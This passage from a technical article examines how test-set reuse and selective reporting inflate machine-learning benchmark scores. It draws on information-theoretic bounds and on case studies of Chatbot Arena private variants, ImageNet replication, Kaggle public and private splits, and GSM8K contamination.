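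Adding random noise to the scores also limits the information they carry. If the sampling error and the added noise are both normal, Russo and Zou's formula gives ½·ln(1 + β) nats per score, where β is the variance of the sampling error divided by that of the noise. Noise as large as the sampling error limits each score to 0.35 nats, so 100 scores carry at most 35 nats and the cap is 19 points. Russo and Zou recommend increasing the noise slowly as submissions accumulate. The average error then grows with the fourth root of the number of submissions, instead of the square root. However, developers see less accurate scores, and late submissions get the least accurate ones.

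### How much inflation to expect from picking a winner

We can compare the cap with the actual inflation for the leaderboard that only names the best of 100 fixed models. Suppose all 100 models have a population accuracy of 80% and make their mistakes independently. Each score has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the highest of 100 normal scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 84.5%, which is 4.5 points above its population accuracy.

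The cap of 6.8 points is about 50% larger than the true figure. More than half of the difference comes from allowing for models with 50% accuracy, whose scores vary more. With a standard deviation of 1.8 points instead of 2.2, the cap would be 5.4 points. The rest comes from the cap's multiplier, √(2·ln 100), which is 3.03, while the true multiplier is 2.51.

If developers submit 900 more models of the same quality, the top score rises to about 85.8%. Despite the tenfold increase in submissions, the new leader's false gain over the old leader would be only 1.3 points, but it would be 5.8 points over a baseline model run only once.

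Real models tend to fail on the same items, so these figures are probably too high. If every pair of scores has a correlation of one half, the expected inflation is 3.2 points for 100 models and 4.1 for 1,000, and the false gain is 0.9 points. The cap stays at 6.8 points for 100 models because each model is still equally likely to win, so the winner's identity still has an entropy of ln 100 nats.

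A clear leader lowers the cap, as in Russo and Zou's simulation. If one model has 90% accuracy and the other 99 have 80%, the cap is well under half a point. But calculating that cap requires knowing the population accuracies, which the benchmark is supposed to estimate. Organisers who know only the number of submissions have to use the cap of 6.8 points.

### What a six-point gap requires

By the earlier formula, an average gap of g requires at least 2ng² nats, so an average gap of six points on 500 items requires at least 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. That is enough to identify one of about 37 equally likely models. Spread over 100 submissions, it is about a twentieth of a bit each.

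Almost any leaderboard releases more information than this. Six yes/no answers can carry 6 bits, or about 4.2 nats. A single exact score can carry 6.2 nats, which allows a gap of 7.9 points in the next model developers build. Organisers could rule out a six-point gap by counting information only if they showed that developers had learned almost nothing about the items, which they can rarely do for a small benchmark in regular use.

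The bound is a maximum, so it does not show that a six-point gap is likely. If the models were independent and all had a true accuracy of 80%, it would take well over a thousand submissions for the winner's score to be six points too high on average.

### Chatbot Arena and its private variants

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, is a real example of choosing the best of several finished models. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so a model 10 points ahead should win 51.4% of the time, and one 100 points ahead should win 64%.

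Before releasing a model, a company can test several variants on Chatbot Arena under code names, then release the one it prefers. Only that one appears on the public leaderboard. To find out how common this was, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Based on the answers, they attributed 27 private variants for the main leaderboard to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Including the separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. A few attributions may be mistaken, because models sometimes give wrong answers about who made them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

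Unlike the 500-item benchmark, Arena collects new votes for each variant, mostly on new prompts, so a company has no fixed set of items to tune its models to. This largely separates the effect of choosing a lucky winner from the effect of reusing items, though some reuse remains because visitors often ask the same things. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

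### How large the lift is

Suppose a company tests N identical variants, whose scores differ only by luck, and publishes the highest score. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on n votes has a standard deviation σ of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. They give the expected lift as σ√(2·ln N), or 17.7 points for 50 variants. This is an upper limit, because it matches Russo and Zou's cap for a choice that carries ln N nats. The expected maximum of 50 normal scores is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a lift of 14.3 points.

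| Identical variants tested | Expected lift with 3,000 votes each | Cap with 3,000 votes each | Expected lift with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 points | 7.5 points | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 9.8 points | 13.6 points | 16.9 points |
| 27 | 12.7 points | 16.3 points | 22.0 points |
| 50 | 14.3 points | 17.7 points | 24.7 points |

A model whose score is 14 points too high is predicted to win 52% of votes against an equally good opponent, when it would really win 50%. This overstates its quality only slightly, but leaderboard scores are close together, so it can move the model up several places.

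Singh and colleagues reported much larger lifts for variants that differ in quality. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (The paper's summary of this part gives about 100 points for ten variants, which does not match the main text or the appendix.) The size of the lift depends mainly on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

Arena's operators disputed these figures. In a published response, they put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they object that the simulation mixes up real differences between the variants with luck in their scores. They argue that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job.

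An example in the appendix of *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows how much this distinction matters. In it, 50 variants receive 3,000 votes each, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The paper puts the "bias" at about 56 points. With the true expected maximum, the best published score would be about 47 points above the average variant. Luck accounts for only 9% of the variance in the published scores and, with normal distributions, for 9% of the winner's lead. The chosen variant is therefore about 43 points better than average, and its score is only about 4 points too high. That is less than the 14 points for identical variants because luck has less effect on which variant wins when their quality differs widely.

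The operators are mostly right, then, about how far a published score exceeds the model's true one. Their estimate of 11 points is fairly close to the 14 points that the simple formula gives. But this does not answer the complaint about fairness that Singh and colleagues also make. They show in a simulation that a company with weaker models on average can overtake a stronger rival if it can test many variants and the rival submits only one. This would be true even if every score were exact. Arena replied that any company may test as many variants as it likes, within the site's capacity, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024.

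A variant whose higher Arena score is not due to chance may still be better only at winning Arena votes. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model with different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from the site, the version with the most Arena data won 49.9% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, and the version with none won 23.5%. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, accuracy fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 65.9% with the most. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human votes, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard. If it does, the problem is construct validity, and new votes from the same visitors would not reveal it.

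### The experiment with real submissions

Singh and colleagues also tested selection on the live site. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

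Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. The intervals extended about 21 points either side of each score, which implies a standard error of about 15 points for the difference, so a difference of 17 points is ordinary. But this does not refute the argument about selection, because a company exploits ordinary noise when it publishes the better of two scores. With that much noise, choosing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average.

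The result for the larger model is harder to interpret. The 38-point difference is a little over twice its standard error, so the versions probably differ in quality, but luck may account for a good part of it. One pair of each kind is too few to estimate the average lift, and nobody outside the companies knows the scores of the unreleased private variants.

### Fresh votes and the current rules

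The votes a model collects after it becomes public have no selection bias, because nobody used them to choose the model. If the leaderboard pools private and public votes, the remaining inflation is proportional to the private votes' share of the total. After 3,000 private votes and 2,000 public ones, three fifths of the original inflation remains, so 14.3 points become 8.6. It takes 27,000 public votes to reduce the inflation to a tenth of its original size. If the leaderboard drops the private votes, the inflation disappears at once, but the score is noisier for a while.

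Arena has changed its rules on this since the dispute. Under an earlier version, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a public model would normally collect 3,000 votes before its ranking counted as settled. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site introduced a "preliminary" tag on 18 September 2025 for every model tested anonymously before its release. The tag stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but the changelog doesn't specify how many.

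The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several variants privately, with no fixed limit apart from the site's capacity. Arena gives each company its results in private, and a company can withdraw a variant during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on the number of variants, for example three at a time. The private testing terms were the same in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, and the changelog shows no later change up to 26 October 2026.

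The rules include nothing about discarding the private votes when a model is released. Arena can restrict a score to recent votes, as it did in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason for the change.

The minimum number of votes is now 1,000, although Arena says models typically get more. At that minimum, the standard deviation of a score is 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would start out about 22 points too high. Pooling 1,000 new votes with the old ones would halve that excess.

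## ImageNet: counting the bits in a model's description

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its 2012 edition became the standard test for image-recognition models. That edition has 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, in 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" and "throne". The organisers never released the labels of the test images and limited how often teams could submit answers. Most researchers therefore developed and compared their models on the validation images, whose labels are public, and these became the test set in practice. Tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, and its images have stayed the same since 2012, so if years of reuse ruin a benchmark, the damage should be visible here.

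Adding up the feedback that developers received gives no useful limit on the gap. An exact score on 50,000 items carries up to 10.8 nats, so a thousand scores allow an average gap of 33 points, and about 9,200 scores allow one of 100 points. Nobody knows how many times developers have scored models on the validation images, but the total must be far higher than 9,200.

### A message to a sleeping expert

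Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, get around this by measuring the length of a model's description, regardless of how developers arrived at the model. They imagine an expert who knew everything about machine learning, mathematics and statistics up to the moment the organisers created the test set, then fell asleep. Years later the expert wakes up, receives the training images and a message, and has to build a model that performs as well as the published one. The model's description length is the number of bits in the shortest message that makes this possible.

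The message only has to give the model's design and training recipe. It can leave out the tens of millions of parameters because the expert can retrain the network from random values.

Information about the test images can reach the rebuilt model only through the message. A message of k bits carries at most k·ln 2 nats, so by the data-processing inequality the rebuilt model can't carry more than that about the test set. Xu and Raginsky's bound then becomes

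average gap ≤ √(k·ln 2/(2n)).

For 426 bits and 50,000 items, the bound is 5.4 points. The true mutual information is probably much smaller, because many of the choices in the message would have been the same with different test images. But the message length can be counted without any record of past submissions. The information that Russo and Zou add up grows with every round of testing, whereas the message gets longer only if the final model becomes more complicated.

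Arora and Zhang prove a sharper result, which also holds with high probability and not just on average. Let p̂ be a model's error rate on the test and p its error rate over the population. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model with a description of at most C bits satisfies

p ≤ p̂ + √(2·ln 2·p(1−p)·(k + log₂(C/δ))/n).

Since p appears on both sides, they solve for the largest value that satisfies the inequality. The proof has three steps.

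1. Take one fixed model with a population error rate p of at most 50%. The chance that its test error is at least ε too low is at most exp(−nε²/(2p(1−p))).
2. There are at most 2^k messages of k bits, and so at most 2^k models with descriptions of that length. Multiplying by 2^k covers all of them.
3. Give each possible length from 1 to C an equal share of the failure probability δ, and solve for ε.

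This is the same counting argument that limited the number of transcripts on a leaderboard, applied to messages. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) trace the idea to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues and test it with AI agents in place of the imaginary expert.

### The results for two networks

Arora and Zhang applied the theorem to two image networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264, with C = 5,000 and 95% confidence. They used top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the model's five best guesses.

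| Model | Top-5 error on the 50,000 images | Limit if the expert knows AlexNet | Limit if the expert does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 7.39% (426 bits) | 8.49% (729 bits) |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 8.08% (362 bits) | 9.55% (741 bits) |

The network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Its developers had built it using the 2010 edition, and their paper was due before the 2012 contest began. If its design did not depend on the 2012 images, the expert is allowed to know about it, and the message can leave out the image-cropping and training routines that later networks copied from it.

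The scores of these two networks are therefore at most 2.8 to 4.3 points too good. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues report that top-5 accuracy improved by about 17 points from AlexNet to the best models of 2019. If the later models have descriptions of similar length, most of that progress is real. However, this limit is too large to confirm that ResNet-152 is really 0.8 points better than DenseNet-264.

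### How they counted the bits

The messages combine English, equations and network diagrams. For example, they have to explain batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network, because both networks use it and researchers invented it after 2012. Arora and Zhang turn its equation into a diagram with seven variables and constants, five operations and twelve arrows.

- Each of the twelve arrows costs 5 bits, 4 to identify where it leads and 1 for the order of the terms, which makes 60 bits.
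- Each of the five operations comes from a list of 25 and costs 5 bits, which makes 25 bits.
- The constant 0.01 costs 8 bits.

The total is 93 bits, rounded up to 100. The overall layout of ResNet-152 takes another 86 bits, because the network mostly repeats a few kinds of block.

The bits in English text can be counted in two ways. The figures in the table assume 1 bit per character, because good language models can compress Wikipedia text to about that size. The alternative is 10 bits per word, enough to pick one word from an 875-word vocabulary like the one in aircraft maintenance manuals. With this second method, the description of ResNet-152 takes 556 or 1,032 bits, and its limit rises to 7.89% or 9.49%. The limits for DenseNet-264 become 8.47% and 10.35%.

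### Weak points in the count

The choice of encoding has a limited effect on the gap, which grows roughly with the square root of the message length. If ResNet-152 needed 2,000 bits, about twice the longest estimate, its population error would still be at most 12.2%.

More fundamentally, the code must not depend on the test set. Arora and Zhang chose their vocabulary long after 2012, knowing which networks they wanted to describe. Their list has only ten kinds of network layer, so naming one takes 4 bits. An expert in 2012 might have needed a list of 1,000, and naming a layer would then take 10 bits. The overall layout of ResNet-152 names five such layers, so the longer list would add 30 bits and raise the limit by about 0.1 points. Hindsight about which layers to list therefore seems to have little effect on the limit.

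It is harder to check whether the expert could rebuild a network from one of the messages. Arora and Zhang report no attempt to do this, and the message for ResNet-152 contains a mistake. Following its instructions literally would halve the image's width and height in each of the fifty blocks, leaving a single pixel after six. The correction would take only a few bits, but the sleeping expert could not fill in the right design without it, as people who already know ResNet will do without noticing.

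The expert's ignorance also helps account for ideas that became popular because they did well on ImageNet. A present-day expert could rebuild the network from the words "ResNet-152, usual settings". But the field chose those settings partly by their ImageNet scores, so the short message would leave out much of the information about the test set. Under Arora and Zhang's rule, every such idea has to be spelled out and its bits counted. Only the exemption for AlexNet depends on what its developers said about its history, so the 729-bit figure is safer.

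Finally, the theorem applies to the model the expert builds, not to the published one. If developers trained ten copies from different random starts and published the one that scored highest, the expert's copy would probably score a little lower. Arora and Zhang require the recipe to work for at least half of all random starts, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

### The rebuilt test set

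Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new images by following ImageNet's original procedure. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period and showed them to paid online workers in grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who said it belonged to the class. For each class, the researchers then chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original validation images.

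Every model did worse on the new images. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's best guess, fell 11 to 14 points for most models, far more than the sampling error of about 1 point.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
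| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The models' ranking hardly changed, and a straight line fits the results well: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 1.19, so each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. If later models had scored higher because of more tuning on the old images, their gains should have shrunk on the new images, giving a slope below 1. Recht and colleagues repeated the exercise on CIFAR-10 and found a slope of 1.69.

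They attribute the drop to distribution shift, partly for this reason and partly because small changes in how they chose the images had large effects. When they took the ten pictures per class with the highest selection frequencies, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. It was 3.2 points lower with pictures chosen at random from those above a selection frequency of 0.7, and 11.8 points lower with the matched pictures. All three sets contain correctly labelled photos from the same pool. The 11-point drop for Fisher vectors, a method that predates the modern networks, also suggests that something other than years of tuning made the new images harder.

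The description-length bound also supports this conclusion. ResNet-152 had a top-1 error of 21.7% on the original images. Arora and Zhang's formula limits the inflation in that score to at most 4.9 points for a description length of 426 bits and 7.8 points for 1,032 bits. The network's accuracy fell by 11.3 points, so at least 3.5 points of the fall (with a sampling error of about one point) must have another cause.

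### What the new images cannot separate

Much of that other cause was a flaw in the matching. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that votes from ten workers are a noisy measure of how clear a picture is. Suppose eight out of ten accept a picture from Flickr. Most candidates there are less clear than that, so the vote probably overstates this picture's clarity a little. A picture from ImageNet with the same eight votes had already been filtered for quality, so its vote is more likely to be accurate. Matching the votes therefore produces a harder test, through the same winner's curse that inflates leaderboard scores.

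Engstrom and colleagues showed all the new images and some of the old ones to 40 workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurement had put the new ones slightly ahead. After correcting for this, they estimate that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remain unexplained. The corrected slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, so gains on the old images carry over about one for one.

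Nobody can say how much of the remaining 3.6 points is an adaptivity gap. To find out, researchers would need the models' accuracy on fresh images from exactly the original distribution, and no such images exist. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that differences between individual workers explain some of the 3.6 points. The description-length bound doesn't help, because even its lowest limit, 4.9 points, is larger than the remaining gap.

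Recht and colleagues concede that reuse may have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave both the ranking and the slope unchanged.

The slope could also hide some inflation that grew over time, because harder images alone can push it above 1. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, AlexNet's fall from 56.5% to 44.0% implies that the best network should fall from 82.9% to 73.7%, for a slope of about 1.13 between the two. It fell to 72.2%. A slightly different spread of difficulty would explain the extra 1.5 points, so they are not evidence of overfitting, but an adaptivity gap of that size would be very hard to detect in this data.

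*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* also attributes the drop mainly to distribution shift, but adds that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test set.

A cleaner check requires test items that were set aside at the start, and MNIST, a much older benchmark of handwritten digits, has some. Its makers distributed only 10,000 of the 60,000 digits in its test set. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed the full set. On the 50,000 unused digits, error rates differed slightly after 25 years of experiments, but the classifiers' ranking was still broadly reliable. Kaggle competitions, which keep part of their test data hidden, offer many more checks of this kind.

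### Models that make the same mistakes

The gap may have stayed small partly because image models tend to err on the same images. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. On average, pairs agreed on 85% of images. Models with the same accuracy but independent mistakes would have agreed on 62%.

Because of this agreement, sampling noise partly cancels when two models are compared on the same test. The difference between their results on each image is 1 or −1 if exactly one model is right, and 0 otherwise. If exactly one is right on a share d of images and their population accuracies differ by Δ, the standard error of the difference in their scores on n images is √((d − Δ²)/n). For two equally accurate models on 50,000 images, this gives 0.28 percentage points when d is 38% and 0.17 when d is 15%.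 Yadav and Bottou give the same reason for the stable order of classifiers on MNIST, where all are tested on the same digits.

It also reduces the winner's curse. If 1,000 equally good models agree with each other on 85% of the images, the best score will be only about 0.4 points too high on average. Simply picking the best of many finished models can't inflate the score much on a test this large.

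Mania and colleagues prove a general bound for k models that developers fix in advance. Suppose N representative models are enough for every one of the k to have close relatives among them, agreeing on at least a share η of items. Then the chance that any score is off by ε or more is at most

2N·exp(−nε²/2) + 2k·exp(−(nε/4)·ln(1 + ε/(4(1−η)))).

As η approaches 1, the second term disappears, and the number of representatives matters instead of the number of models. A sharper numerical calculation for ImageNet gives the number of models one could test with 95% confidence that every score is within 1 point of its true value. The ordinary union bound allows 257,397 models, and assuming 85% agreement between models allows about four times as many. If all models are also assumed to get the easy images right and make independent mistakes on the others, the number rises to 100 million.

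Those numbers apply only to fixed models. If developers respond to exact scores, there are 50,001 possible second models and 2.5 billion possible third ones. Mania and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, and the number of safe submissions can still grow quadratically if a small enough set of representatives covers all the models a developer might have built. This condition is hard to check because almost all of those models were never built.

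### A thousand possible answers

ImageNet's many classes may also protect it. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, consider an attacker who knows nothing about the labels and learns only from k exact scores. With m equally likely classes, pure guessing gets a share 1/m of the items right. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker's final score exceeds this by less than

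2·max{√(b/(nm)), b/n}, where b = k·ln(n+1) + ln(1/δ).

For 100 scores on 50,000 items at 95% confidence, this bound is 20.8 points with two classes, 9.3 points with ten and 4.3 points with a thousand. Random answers to a thousand-class test nearly always score close to 0.1%, so there are few lucky scores to exploit. The proof counts possible transcripts. Feldman and colleagues note that it also works for any other feedback if b includes the information in that feedback instead of k·ln(n+1).

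Real developers know far more than this attacker. Feldman and colleagues started with a network that classified 75.1% of the ImageNet images correctly and tried to raise its score using 5,200 simulated submissions. They gained 0.42 points when they used the network's confidence in each class as a starting point, and 1.44 points when they also concentrated on the 10,000 images where the network was least confident. The gain rose to 3.0 points when they considered only the network's top two guesses for those images, which turns a thousand-class problem into a two-class one.

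So a good model removes much of the protection, since it has already ruled out nearly all the wrong classes. Even so, 5,200 exact scores yielded only 3 points, though they could in theory support an average gap of 75 points. An honest developer is unlikely to stumble on this method.

### Developers who forget

Ordinary developers also make limited use of past results. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, represent what a developer knows as a list of numbers, called the state, that is updated after each new score. They call a developer progressive if old results lose influence over time. This means that when two developers with different histories see the same new score, the difference between their states shrinks to at most λ times its previous size, for a fixed λ below 1.

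If the state has limited precision, an old result eventually stops affecting it at all. The developer then behaves exactly like someone who has seen only the last K scores, and the error after t rounds grows in proportion to √(K·log(t)/n). If the state is a single number with two decimal places and moves by at most as much as the score does, K is 9 for λ = 0.5 and 67 for λ = 0.9. On ImageNet, 9 exact scores allow an average gap of up to 3.1 points and 67 allow up to 8.5, regardless of the number of rounds.

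Zrnic and Hardt also study conservative developers, who settle on a view early and react less and less to new scores. Their error also grows very slowly with the number of rounds, but the proof requires the leaderboard to add random noise to its scores, which ImageNet never did.

Only some kinds of forgetting limit overfitting. Zrnic and Hardt show that a developer who can see only the last few models and their scores may overfit as badly as one who remembers everything, because the latest model can retain information from earlier scores. This is a realistic concern for ImageNet, where ResNet and DenseNet were built with routines from AlexNet. The guarantee also fails without the limit on precision, because a developer could store the whole history in distant decimal places.

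Arora and Zhang object that a hypothesis about researchers' memories seems impossible to test. Their method doesn't need such a hypothesis, because describing batch normalisation takes the same hundred bits whether a developer found it in a paper from last month or from years ago.

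## Kaggle and GSM8K: hidden items and public items

The new ImageNet pictures were harder than the old ones, so nobody could say how much of the models' drop in accuracy came from overfitting. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, avoids this problem by randomly splitting each competition's test items into a public part and a private part. Participants download all the items without the answers, and they don't know which part an item belongs to. They submit predictions for the whole set, but Kaggle shows them only their scores on the public part until the competition ends. The private scores decide who wins.

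Because the public and private parts come from one pool, they differ in difficulty only by chance. Participants can adapt to the public scores but not to the private ones, so a submission's public score minus its private score directly estimates its adaptivity gap.

### The gap in 120 competitions

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 34 of them, the score was the share of items a submission got right. For each of these, they averaged the difference between public and private scores over all submissions. Most of the averages lay between −2 and +2 points and were spread evenly around zero, as expected from chance.

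Five competitions had larger averages, but all five had flaws that could explain the larger averages without overfitting. The organisers of one, TAU Robot Surface Detection, confirmed that its public and private parts were not random samples of the same data. In another, the roughly 4,000 test items were brain recordings from only seven people, so there were far fewer than 4,000 independent items. Each of the other three had a public or private part with few items (90, 100 and 209). At 80% accuracy, a score on 90 items has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

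An average over all submissions can hide inflation at the top of the leaderboard, where selection is strongest, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the 10% of submissions with the best public scores. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, the largest deviation among these submissions was about 1 point. The table compares this deviation with the bound √(I/(2n)), calculated in two ways.

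| Competition | Submissions | Public items | Cap for the best of that many fixed models | Cap counting every exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 0.5 points | 94 points |
| Allstate insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 0.9 points | over 100 points |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 4.0 points | over 100 points |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 0.3 points | 27 points |

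The measured deviations are much closer to the caps for fixed models, as if most participants had made little use of their earlier scores.

Public and private scores differed by about 1 point in two of the four competitions. In the speech competition, the private scores were higher, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and a point is about one standard error on 3,171 items. In the Allstate competition, the public scores were higher. Russo and Zou's formula for the average of several leaders limits the inflation from picking the top tenth of fixed models in that competition to 0.4 points, and the chance difference between the two parts has a standard error of about 0.2 points. A full point is slightly more than selection and chance would easily explain, so participants may have adapted a little to the public scores, unless the split had an undiscovered flaw.

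A more sensitive test also hints at mild overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce a score difference at least as large as the real one. In most of the popular competitions, improbably large differences were more common than chance would predict. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, made before the team had any scores to adapt to. But with hundreds of thousands of items, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so the gaps may still be very small.

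The other 86 competitions used different scoring rules and had similar results, though Roelofs and colleagues could not compute error bars from the data. Based on the competitions scored by accuracy, they suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set. At that size, the cap for the best of 35,000 fixed models is 2.3 points.

### The same search with and without test scores

Kaggle's records can't show what participants would have built without seeing the public scores. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, three researchers at Delft University of Technology made this comparison in a controlled experiment. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks, with eight model designs on each. For every design, they repeated the following procedure 30 times.

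1. Split the data at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set, with the last two equal in size.
2. Draw 30 random configurations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers fix before training. Train a model with each configuration.
3. Select the model with the best validation score and, separately, the model with the best test score.
4. Record how much higher the test-tuned model scores on the test set than the validation-tuned model.

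The researchers drew all 30 configurations without looking at any scores, so choosing among them reveals at most ln 30 ≈ 3.4 nats of information about the test set. The assumptions behind the cap √(ln 30/(2n)) therefore hold by design, which is rare for a real benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task | Test items | Average inflation | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | Simplified handwritten digits | 736 | 1.1 points | 4.8 points |
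| CIFAR-10 | Small images | 11,040 | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 509 | 1.8 points | 5.8 points |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 750 | 1.3 points | 4.8 points |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,763 | 0.6 points | 3.1 points |

The inflation was between a tenth and a third of the cap. If the 30 models had been equally good and made independent mistakes, the best score on RTE would have been about 4.2 points too high, so most of the shortfall comes from differences in quality and from shared mistakes. On the image benchmarks, the same configuration often scored best on both sets, and access to the test scores brought no gain in 41% of the MNIST-1D runs and 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs.

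Tuning every model on the test set hardly changed the rankings. The eight designs kept the same order on three benchmarks, and two adjacent designs swapped places on each of the other two. The designs that swapped differed by 0.3 points or less, well within the variation between runs. But when the researchers tuned one model at a time on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival.

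### How their measure relates to the adaptivity gap

The Delft researchers compared the test scores of two models, one chosen with the test set and one with the validation set. On average, the difference should agree with the adaptivity gap, which is the difference between one model's test score and its population accuracy. The validation and test sets are random samples of the same size, so models chosen with either set have the same population accuracy on average. The test set played no part in choosing the validation-tuned model, so that model's test score is an unbiased estimate of its population accuracy.

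The measures can differ in a single run. If one configuration scores best on both sets, the measured inflation is zero even if that configuration was lucky on the test set.

The researchers also tested their CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newer images. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned models 86.12%, so the advantage from test tuning disappeared on new images, as expected if it came only from luck. Choosing configurations by their CIFAR-10.1 scores gained about 0.4 points on those same images, just over three times the inflation on the larger test sets. Sampling noise explains this difference almost exactly, since it is 3.4 times as large for 2,000 images at 86% accuracy as for 11,040 images at 94%.

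The experiment covers only a mild form of reuse, random search, which ignores earlier results. A developer who studies those results before choosing the next configuration could overfit more. The researchers acknowledge this and say they have not seen such methods used to tune on test data in practice. Most of their searches also stopped at 30 configurations. They tried 100 for one design, with 10,000 test items, and the inflation stayed small.

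### When developers have the answers

To find out how far the scores could rise, the Delft researchers also trained the same designs directly on the test items, using the same computers. This let the models learn the answers, and every design scored at least 98.9%. Choosing configurations by test score had closed at most 9.6% of the gap to that ceiling.

Anyone can do this with a public benchmark, and a language model's developers can do it by accident if their training data is contaminated. A well-known example is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, of which 1,319 form the test. A typical problem is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week.

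If a model has trained on the test items, the bound has to include what it learned from them, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. On 1,319 items, the bound reaches 100 points when the model has learned 2 nats of information per question, enough to pick the right answer from about seven equally likely ones. A leaked answer can easily provide that much to a model that couldn't have worked it out.

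### Writing a second GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the gap by commissioning a new test, GSM1k, from human writers. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and wrote new ones that took the same number. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. After a final quality check, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained. The researchers removed another 170 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

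They checked the match in three ways.

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would succeed 20% of the time.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test may be slightly easier.
- Two older language models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both.

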